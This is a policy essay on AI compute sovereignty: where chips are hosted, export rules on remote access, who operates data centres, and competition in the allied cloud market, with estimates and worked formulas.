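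Hosting data centres has brought the host countries little frontier capability. Data centre capacity under contract in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW, but neither Malaysia nor Thailand has a frontier developer. The host countries gained construction work, rent and some taxes, while Moonshot, if Kratsios is right, got a model close to the American frontier.

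This is strong evidence that a developer doesn't need chips in its own country, but weaker evidence that hosting never helps. Most of the Malaysian sites are only a few years old, and Malaysia had no developer ready to use spare capacity, whereas South Korea has several. Chinese developers also have chips and many skilled researchers at home, so a country without either could not expect the same result from renting a cluster.

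Chinese developers are much closer to American ones than their computing power alone would predict. ServerNews reports IFP's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, while the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a 16-fold lead is two years of growth. IFP names distillation as one of the main reasons the gap in capability is smaller. If so, some of the Chinese models' capability comes from American models and took far less computing to reproduce than to develop. Allied developers could also use published research and open models, but have not come as close.

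### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States closed most of this route on 19 November 2026 with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security said would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The requirement therefore also covers computing supplied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

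"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}$$

That is plenty for a customer service chatbot, but a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. An operator can't stay below the limit by spreading one customer across several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

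The rule controls exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

The rule affected some host countries within days. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Damac, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. A host country that relies on foreign tenants can evidently lose them without having gained an AI developer of its own.

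Chinese developers also expect setbacks. 정 reports that Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, was having difficulty with a model due in November, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost foreign computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months. That is only modestly longer than IFP's 6.5 months, and Wang already put the American lead at six to nine months.

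China's total capacity would still grow if it lost only its rentals. Without the 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, IFP's projection for the end of 2027 would be 6 million, 30% more than a year earlier. The effect would be much greater if the United States enforced the limits on rentals and also stopped smuggling and withdrew the licences that let China buy Nvidia's H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that American capacity in 2027 would then be 12 times the total available to Chinese companies, compared with 6 times otherwise. By 2030 the ratio could range from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows.

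### Evidence that could settle the question

China's lag after February 2027 will show how much access to chips matters. If it grows from IFP's figure of 6.5 months to a year or more, losing rented capacity probably slowed Chinese developers, although analysts would have to rule out a crackdown on distillation as the cause. If the lag barely changes, chips matter less than both American hawks and European planners suppose. Neither result would show that hosting creates capability, but a long lag would show the value of having some chips where a foreign government can't end the lease.

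To test hosting itself, one would need to know how much of a country's capacity its own developers use. The capacity that could help them build better models is

$$R = C \times a \times r$$

where $C$ is what the country hosts, $a$ is the share its developers can use and $r$ is the share of that which they devote to research and training. If OpenAI took all of the 2 million H100-equivalents expected at Stargate UAE, $a$ would be zero and the Emirati developers would gain nothing directly. If they got a fifth and used half of that for research, they would have 200,000, less than a quarter of OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025. Host governments could publish both shares without revealing any company's secrets, and could write the first into contracts.

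Comparing South Korea and Norway over the next few years could help show whether hosting computing capacity brings frontier capability. South Korea plans to give many of its chips to its own developers, while Norway is likely to host mostly foreign customers. If hosting data centers is enough to build capability, researchers and new model developers should start to gather in Norway too. If capability depends on who uses the chips, Korean models should improve relative to the frontier and Norway should see little change. Because South Korea has a head start, the best measure is how much the gap between each country's models and the frontier changes after its large clusters open. If a Korean developer caught up using chips in Texas, that would be even stronger evidence that use matters more than location.

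## Whether the host country controls the computing on its soil

Norway may never have a frontier developer, but it can tax the data centres on its soil, inspect them and, if necessary, cut off their electricity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and change it. Every host country has some legal sovereignty over a data centre, but it may have almost no operational sovereignty if a foreign company runs the machines.

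### What a government may want to do

| Aim | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Tax the site | Location, though a foreign owner can move some of the profit |
| Inspect it | Location for the building, operator for the work the chips are doing |
| Regulate it | Location, and how much the operator wants to stay |
| Keep services running in a crisis | Operator and model developer from the first day, chip supplier within a few years |
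| Deny service to others | Location to shut down the whole site, operator to cut off one customer |

Tax is the simplest of these. A host could collect more than half a billion dollars from one 100 MW site, judging by the value of India's tax holiday. A foreign owner can reduce this tax by charging its local subsidiary for software or management, and the developer whose model runs on the chips may earn its profits in another country.

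Inspectors can count a data center's racks and read its electricity meter, but they can't tell from this whose model is running or what it is for. The operator's records show who rented which chips and for how long, so a government that wants to know more needs the operator's cooperation or a law that compels it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host can make cloud companies take local partners, keep data in the country and share some of their knowledge. They think a host can negotiate more easily with a company that has sunk money into the country than with one that serves it from another continent. But governments can also regulate companies with no data centre on their soil, as the EU does through the GDPR, so hosting mainly makes the rules easier to enforce. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act goes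 further, with four tiers of sovereignty requirements meant to keep non-European companies from running the infrastructure for sensitive work.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often the operator is foreign. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign computing projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or clouds. They checked the sources by hand, and searched Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries.

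They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, and assigned it to the country where it was headquartered. They began with 26 well-known companies, ten of them American, and then checked each case to exclude companies that had only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
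| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tend to be large and make up about half of the total value. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share of value at about 53%, but they seem to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without those companies, the share would be about 49%.

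The biggest gap in the data is that 36% of project value has no known operator. Depending on who runs those projects, the American share could be as low as 48% or as high as 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Richardson and colleagues think their estimate may understate the American role, but the unidentified operators could also be mostly local, because American cloud companies tend to publicize their projects and the starting list included only four companies from outside the United States and China.

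Richardson and colleagues also warn that they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, that many projects had no published value, and that some governments, especially China's, don't report what they build. Their search ended before the Gulf agreements and most of the gigawatt-scale plans. They also searched for "sovereign" projects, which probably made them less likely to find ordinary commercial sites.

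They combine their result with an estimate that the United States hosts 54% of the world's capacity, and calculate that American law might have a claim on

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 76\%$$

of it. The 54% covers hyperscale data centres of every kind. For AI alone, customs data suggest that 72% of computing power has gone to the United States and about 18% to countries other than China. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, the total is 82%. This is the share on which Washington could make a legal claim through the location or the operator. Whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement, on agreements with the host and on whether the company cooperates.

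### The Oxford census

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines the same problem by looking at nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent; and the smaller European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres that customers can choose by location. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine had 225 regions, 132 of which offered AI chips.

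Hawkins and colleagues then applied three tests of sovereignty, based on territory, the provider's nationality and the chip maker's nationality.

| Test | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| Hosts a region with AI chips | 33 |
| Hosts chips suitable for training | 24 |
| Also has a domestic provider | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Also has a domestic chip supplier | The United States and China |

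American companies design over 95% of the world's AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the census. If control also required manufacturing the chips, even the United States would not qualify.

American providers ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese providers 39 and European providers six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States, so American companies must have run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58%. That is close to the 56% of AI value in the review of 775 projects, though that review added up investments instead of counting cloud regions. The EU had 27 AI regions, and companies from outside Europe ran at least 21 of them.

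The census doesn't measure how much capacity a country has. It counts one more AI region in the EU than in the United States, but Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI capacity. Hawkins and colleagues left out smaller local clouds, which they note may matter a lot in their home markets. The census also omits public supercomputers such as JUPITER and the private clusters where frontier developers train their models.

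### What American law can reach, and what the host can compel

A state can make rules for what happens on its territory and for its own companies abroad. Microsoft's data centre in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both German and American law.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make a provider hand over data it controls. Tech Policy Press explains that this applies wherever the data are stored. The act can also cover a European company that does enough business in the United States, so using a European operator reduces the exposure but may not remove it. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. It helps less with AI, since a model usually has to work on readable text.

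Washington can use export controls and sanctions to switch off a service, but not the CLOUD Act, which covers access to data. Export controls apply to American-designed chips in any country, whoever owns them, and Richardson and colleagues found such chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no remote off switch, so a cluster in Lyon would keep running if Washington banned further sales to France. The ban would affect it later, as its chips aged and needed replacing. Withdrawing software would work faster, because a vendor can suspend or revoke a licence, or its government can make it do so, even when the customer owns the hardware (S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* discusses this risk).

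The host country also has strong powers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained international payment records by subpoena from SWIFT, a Belgian company, because SWIFT kept copies at a centre in the United States. SWIFT later opened a Swiss centre and stopped storing records of intra-European payments in the United States, so Washington had to negotiate with the EU for access to them.

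An American provider could break European law by obeying an American judge, because under the GDPR a foreign court order isn't by itself a valid ground for sending personal data abroad. The provider would have to weigh the size of any European fine against the threat of prosecution in the United States.

### When access was cut

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, in a letter that a US official confirmed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around a Fable 5 safeguard that stops people from using the model to find software vulnerabilities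 (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

The order restricted access by nationality, but foreigners and Americans used the same cloud service. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* concludes that the only practical way to comply was to turn the models off for everyone. The title of a British newsletter, informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, describes the foreign customer's experience as "Off, back on, out of our hands".

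Hosting the chips would have made no difference to most users. Suppose three organisations in Frankfurt relied on AI that week. A bank that used Fable 5 through an American cloud's local data centre would have lost access to it. A hospital that ran a downloadable model on the same cloud would have been unaffected, though a different order could have stopped the cloud company from serving it. A university that ran the downloadable model on its own chips would also have been unaffected. All the chips were in Germany, but the three cases differ in who supplied the model and who ran the machines.

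Governments other than the US government can also cause a cut-off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to act sooner, which suggests that a host country's courts are useful when the operator has a business to protect there.

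Security work is especially vulnerable to losing access to AI models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) announced a white paper on what the June order means for British infrastructure, as both attackers and defenders of networks increasingly rely on frontier AI. A utility could lose its best defensive model overnight, while attackers would keep any model they had downloaded.

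Some governments want the power to take over a foreign company's cloud infrastructure if the company halts service, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Seizing the building would be easier than running the service, which would require engineers who know the system, working software licences and a model whose weights are on the site. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Western companies withdrew their technicians and kept buyers away, and Iranian exports nearly stopped.

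A modest fallback may be more useful to a host country than a plan to seize the computing on its soil. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that others can ignore the rules of a government that has no computing capacity of its own, and recommends pooling a small amount as a fallback. Ordinary chat for all 5.6 million Norwegians would need only about 5 MW at ChatGPT's average use in late 2025. Agents would need much more, and the fallback model would probably be either Chinese or weaker than the one it replaced.

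In a report on AI sovereignty, Brookings (2026) calls its wider version of this approach "managed interdependence". Governments would list their dependencies at each layer, from minerals to applications, and fix those they reasonably can. They would also use several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let customers switch between them. This would have helped the Frankfurt bank if it had already tested a second model.

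### Whether a small share gives leverage

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI capacity could gain something like the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They write that even a single-digit percentage share would probably be enough to do real damage if the host could credibly take it offline. Lehdonvirta, one of the researchers behind the Oxford census, has also compared countries that host AI computing with oil producers.

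History gives the argument some support. Arab producers' cuts in late 1973 removed only about 7% of the world's oil supply, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Computing is scarce enough at times that a similar loss would hurt. But the world's oil supply couldn't grow quickly, whereas AI capacity more than doubles in a year. If a host withdraws a share $s$ of world capacity and the rest grows by a factor $g$ a year, the total returns to its old level after

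$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

| Share withdrawn | At 2.2-fold growth, as in 2026 | At 1.25-fold growth, as Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 days | 33 days |
| 5% | 24 days | 84 days |
| 9% | 44 days | 154 days |
| 15% | 75 days | 266 days |

This somewhat understates the loss, because customers have already reserved much of the new capacity and would still have less than they planned for. The comparison with oil should also fit better as growth slows. At today's pace, though, withdrawing 5% would set the world back by less than a month.

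A host has more leverage over a single company. If a developer had a fifth of its chips in one country, the host could cut off that fifth at once, even if those chips were only 1% of the world's total. A threat to do so is also more credible when the chips serve foreigners. Abu Dhabi could close most of its planned campus without much effect on Emirati users, while a French government that closed data centres serving French customers would mainly hurt France.

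Retaliation is the main weakness in the argument. Saudi Arabia can leave its oil in the ground and sell it later, and it doesn't rely on the country it is threatening to replenish its supply. A data centre host needs new chips, which Washington can refuse to license. If deliveries stopped and world capacity kept growing at its current rate, a country with 5% of that capacity would have 2.3% after a year and 1% after two, even if all its existing chips kept working. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that hosts rely on foreign hardware and often on foreign operators, and that a local copy of a model falls behind without updates from its developer. They claim only that hosting is a source of influence, which is easier to defend than the claim that it guarantees sovereignty.

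A host country would also weaken its leverage by using it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says such leverage may be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before suppliers diversify away. SWIFT did much the same after the American subpoenas. A data centre is easier to abandon than an oil field, because its owner has to buy new chips every few years anyway and can put them in another country.

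## How cloud companies compete for allied markets

A country with little power over the data centres within its borders can still bargain as a customer if several companies want its business. Allied governments have many cloud companies to choose from, but most of the money goes to three American ones.

### Who has the market

Businesses and governments worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

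| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Outside the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Outside the top ten | 2% |
| CoreWeave | Not given | 2% |

Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, but the market grew 55%, so Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26%. The three leaders together had 61%, down from the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* gave a year earlier. Their American rivals gained most of the share they lost.

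In Europe, the same three companies have about 70% of the cloud market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that local providers more than tripled their European revenue between 2017 and 2024. But the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to 15%, where it has been since 2022. The largest local providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) cites a draft European Commission text from June 2026 that found no recovery in the local providers' share.

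Official inquiries give somewhat dated figures for two other countries. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure in 2024. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission found that Amazon had 62% of the Korean market in 2021, down from 78% in 2019, while Microsoft had 12% and Naver, the largest Korean provider, had 7%. Comparable figures for Japan, India and the Gulf are hard to find.

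### How well cloud shares measure AI capacity

Cloud revenue includes storage, databases and ordinary web hosting as well as AI, which is the fastest-growing part. In the second quarter of 2026, spending on generative AI cloud services was rising 165% a year, compared with 43% for the whole market, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. A company with a small share of the cloud market can therefore account for much of its growth.

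Chips that a company uses itself don't generate cloud revenue. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had 16% of cloud revenue in late 2026. Meta, which has no large cloud business, used about a million H100-equivalents.

Reselling distorts the figures too. If Microsoft rents chips from a London neocloud and sells the capacity to a French bank, the bank's spending counts towards Microsoft's share. Developers are also hard to classify. Synergy gives Anthropic a 2% share, which comes to $2.5–4.2 billion, allowing for rounding. That is well under half of Anthropic's average quarterly revenue in 2026, so Synergy evidently counts only some of what Anthropic sells.

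Companies' shares of cloud revenue match their shares of ordinary data centre capacity quite well. TechInsights puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 57% of the world's hyperscale capacity, close to their 61% of cloud revenue. For AI, revenue shares indicate reasonably well which company has the customer, but are a poor guide to which company owns the chips.

### Four kinds of seller

Hyperscalers sell the widest range of services and run data centres in many countries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run over 140 hyperscale data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. All three also offer sovereign clouds. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, has its own German companies and EU-based staff, but Amazon owns it, so American law may still apply to it. In France, Bleu,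 which Orange and Capgemini own, runs Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, which Thales controls, runs Google's. French companies control both services but depend on American updates. For classified work, governments can buy systems with no internet connection. In July 2024 Australia announced a ten-year, A$2 billion agreement with Amazon for a top-secret cloud to serve its intelligence agencies and defence forces.

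Neoclouds have a narrower range but have grown quickly. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. The largest customers of two European neoclouds, Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, are American. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at Narvik, in northern Norway, from Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker for about $6.2 billion over five years. The same month Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius, running to 2031, for chips in New Jersey.

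National providers include telecoms companies such as Deutsche Telekom and SoftBank, and cloud companies such as OVHcloud in France, Naver in South Korea and Yotta in India. IO+'s *7 European cloud providers beyond big tech* (2026) describes the European providers' pitch as the usual computing and database services without exposure to the American CLOUD Act. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. The winners were Scaleway of France, groups led by Proximus of Belgium and by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, and StackIT, which belongs to the owner of the Lidl supermarkets.

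Frontier developers have also begun to deal with governments directly. In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, through which it helps partner countries build data centres and offers them a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country. In return, OpenAI asks them to invest in Stargate. The first project under the programme was Stargate in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and SAP announced a smaller project, OpenAI for Germany, in September 2025 for German public employees. SAP's subsidiary Delos would run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud software in German data centres, and SAP planned to expand its capacity there to 4,000 AI chips.

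| Seller | Customer | Size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Australian intelligence and defence | A$2 billion | 10 years |
| Nscale and Aker | Microsoft | About $6.2 billion | 5 years |
| Four European groups | EU institutions | Up to €180 million | 6 years |
| OpenAI and SAP | German public sector | 4,000 chips planned | Not announced |

Microsoft's contract at Narvik is worth about $1.2 billion a year. The Commission's four contracts together are worth at most €30 million a year, roughly one thirty-fifth as much. The comparison is rough because the Commission is buying ordinary cloud services and Microsoft is buying AI capacity in bulk, but it gives an idea of how much public purchasing would have to grow to support a large European AI cloud.

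### What they compete on

When chips are scarce, the delivery date matters more than the price. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three providers as short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for chips it could use at once. A neocloud with power and chips ready in Norway could then charge a high price. By late November, rental prices were falling and some servers were unsold, which gave customers more room to bargain.

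Hyperscalers have an advantage on price because they can raise money more cheaply. If a company pays for equipment worth $K$ in equal instalments over $n$ years, and its capital costs $r$ a year, it needs

$$A = \frac{rK}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

each year to cover the cost. For €1 billion of chips over four years, a hyperscaler whose capital costs 6% needs €289 million a year. A neocloud that pays 12% needs €329 million, or 14% more, before either has paid for electricity or staff. The hyperscaler can also offer discounted chips to a customer that spends heavily on its databases and office software, whereas a neocloud has little else to discount.

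A neocloud can narrow this gap by signing up a hyperscaler as a customer. Microsoft, for example, promises to pay for several years of capacity, and the neocloud uses that promise to borrow money for chips at a lower interest rate than it could get alone. Microsoft gets the capacity sooner than it could build it. But the neocloud becomes dependent on one buyer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Nscale's planned stock market listing came into doubt after Microsoft left one of Nscale's British projects.

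Governments can also lower the price customers pay. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises chips that Indian companies rent to start-ups and researchers, and Indian ministers have quoted a rate of about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. Indian companies win this business because the state pays part of the bill, so their success doesn't show whether they could compete with Amazon for an unsubsidised customer such as a bank.

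Local companies have an advantage in legal assurances. Le Monde Informatique reports that European buyers used to ask mainly where their data were, and now also ask who runs the system, who holds the encryption keys, which country's law applies and how they could leave. A wholly European provider can answer the legal question better than Amazon can, whatever Amazon's staffing rules. Demand for sovereign services has grown accordingly. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, says that demand for its sovereign cloud more than quadrupled between mid-2025 and November 2026. At 165% a year, generative AI cloud services would have grown about 3.7-fold over the same period, so T-Systems may be growing only slightly faster than the AI part of the market. Its figure also reflects customer interest, which isn't yet revenue.

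Hyperscalers can offer better models than local providers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly choose hyperscalers to sell their best ones. Local providers can offer Mistral's models or any others that customers can download. These are good enough for many tasks, but a software company that wants Claude for its programmers will probably buy it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or from Anthropic itself. When Anthropic sells directly, it competes with the cloud companies it rents computing capacity from.

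### Why customers stay

Cloud customers rarely leave. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of British customers switched provider in a year. A customer gains by moving if

$$dST > E + M + C$$

where $S$ is its yearly spending, $d$ is the discount a rival offers, $T$ is the number of years it would benefit, $E$ is the fee for taking its data out, $M$ is the cost of adapting its software and $C$ is the value of any credits or discounts it would lose.

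Suppose an insurer spends €10 million a year on cloud services and a rival provider is 15% cheaper. Switching would save it €6 million over four years. But if the insurer has 60 applications and each costs €100,000 to adapt, the move would also cost €6 million, so the insurer stays. The fee for sending a petabyte of data out of the cloud, about $54,000 at Amazon's standard list prices, is less than 1% of the cost of moving.

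In early 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped charging data transfer fees to customers who leave altogether. Transfer fees matter more to a company that uses two clouds at once and pays whenever it moves data between them. The fees discourage a customer from, say, keeping its records at Microsoft and running a model on them at Scaleway.

The software ties are much stronger. An application written for Amazon's own database may need rewriting before it works anywhere else. Microsoft's licences can also make Windows Server and SQL Server more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Microsoft's own. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, estimates that this costs the British public sector £60 million a year (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). Google would gain if these terms changed, so the estimate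 may be too high.

Hyperscalers also use credits to attract customers who don't yet have anything to move. They give start-ups free computing, often worth $100,000 or more, and by the time it runs out the start-ups have built their products on the hyperscalers' services. Larger customers get discounts for promising to spend a certain amount over several years. The CMA examined these discount agreements and did not find that they harmed competition.

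AI may loosen some of these ties. Kimi K3's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so moving them out of Amazon's cloud would cost around $500 at list prices. A company that runs a downloadable model on Nvidia chips can run it at any neocloud with similar chips, which helps explain how neoclouds grew so quickly. But agents are most useful when they can work with a company's files, email and databases, so a company that keeps its files at Microsoft has a good reason to run its agents there too.

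### Public remedies

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Has applied since September 2025 | Ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds designated on 8 December | Both must comply by June 2027 |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposal | Parliament and member states must agree a text |
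| British case on Microsoft's business software | CMA has proposed a designation | Final decision by 13 February 2027 |

The Data Act gives customers the right to switch cloud provider with at most two months' notice, and normally requires the old provider to complete the move within a further 30 days. From January, providers can't charge for the switch, though they may still pass on the cost of data transfers to customers who use two clouds side by side. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving an application will still be the hard part. The insurer would still have to spend €6 million adapting its software, and would save nothing on the exit fee because Amazon already waives it for customers who leave.

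The Digital Markets Act targets the software ties. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that businesses have to go through to reach their customers. Cloud companies had escaped these duties because the usual test requires 45 million monthly users, and cloud companies sell to organisations whose users are hard to count. The European Commission can also designate a company after an investigation. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced the first two cloud designations, which do not include Google.

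Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that under the EU's Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers must let users move their data continuously and in real time, and must not stop them from switching between software services on the gatekeeper's cloud. These rules do not require Amazon to make its database work like its competitors' databases. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Few of the law's articles were written for cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating how well they fit.

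Britain has moved more slowly. The CMA concluded its cloud investigation in 2025, finding that competition was "not working well", as DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported. It recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on them. In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed that status only for Microsoft, and for its business software rather than its cloud. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, writes that the CMA is looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA said on the same day that both companies could do more to remove the remaining barriers to switching. The CMA has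 not yet imposed anything on either cloud, so critics want commitments it can enforce, as Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, would use public purchasing instead, by applying its four sovereignty tiers to the clouds that public bodies use. Commentators disagree about what it would do. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says that no American provider could legally meet the standards. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), the CCIA, a trade association of mostly American technology companies, objects for much the same reason. But *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) examines the text and argues that it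 is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because its threshold of contributing to "the preservation of public order" leaves out much of what public bodies do. This reading is more convincing because it considers how much public work the rules would cover, and a strict standard won't move much business if it applies to few contracts.

Other allied governments also use purchasing rules, with mixed aims:

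- South Korea's security certification long kept foreign clouds out of most government work. It added a lower tier for less sensitive systems in 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all qualified by spring 2025.
- Japan first chose only American companies for its government cloud. In 2023 it added a Japanese one, Sakura Internet, on condition that Sakura met the technical requirements by March 2026.
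- Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts since 2024 to foreign companies without a regional headquarters in the kingdom, which brings in offices and jobs but does little for Saudi cloud companies.

### Can local suppliers win a lasting share?

Events have supported the argument that scale decides the cloud market. In about 2021, John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, called cloud "a game of scale" and found it almost impossible to imagine much change within five years, according to Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*. Five years later, European providers have about the same market share. TelecomTV's *Europe's cloud players are minnows on their home turf* concludes that they must settle for being niche sovereign suppliers.

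Since then, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Anthropic have shown that newcomers can take several percentage points of the world market in a couple of years. This weakens the claim that size alone protects the leaders, but not the claim that capital decides who can compete, because all three raised or borrowed enormous sums. European neoclouds can raise money too, mainly when an American company has promised to buy the capacity. They may own a meaningful number of chips while Microsoft keeps the customers.

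The best argument for local suppliers is that the market is changing in their favour. AI work is easier to move, governments are more worried about American control, and EU law is making it easier to leave. But local suppliers would need to grow much faster than they have. If the European market grows 40% a year, well below the recent global rate of 55%, they would have to grow about 48% a year to raise their share from 15% to 20% in five years, compared with the roughly 18% a year they achieved from 2017 to 2024.

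Public contracts could provide only part of this. Five percentage points of the 2024 European market is €3 billion a year, or about a hundred times the Commission's sovereign cloud awards. National governments, hospitals and armies spend far more than the Commission, so a strong purchasing rule could matter, but the current proposal doesn't look strong. Local suppliers will probably keep a secure niche in government and regulated industries, and their overall share is more likely to stay near 15% than to reach 20%.

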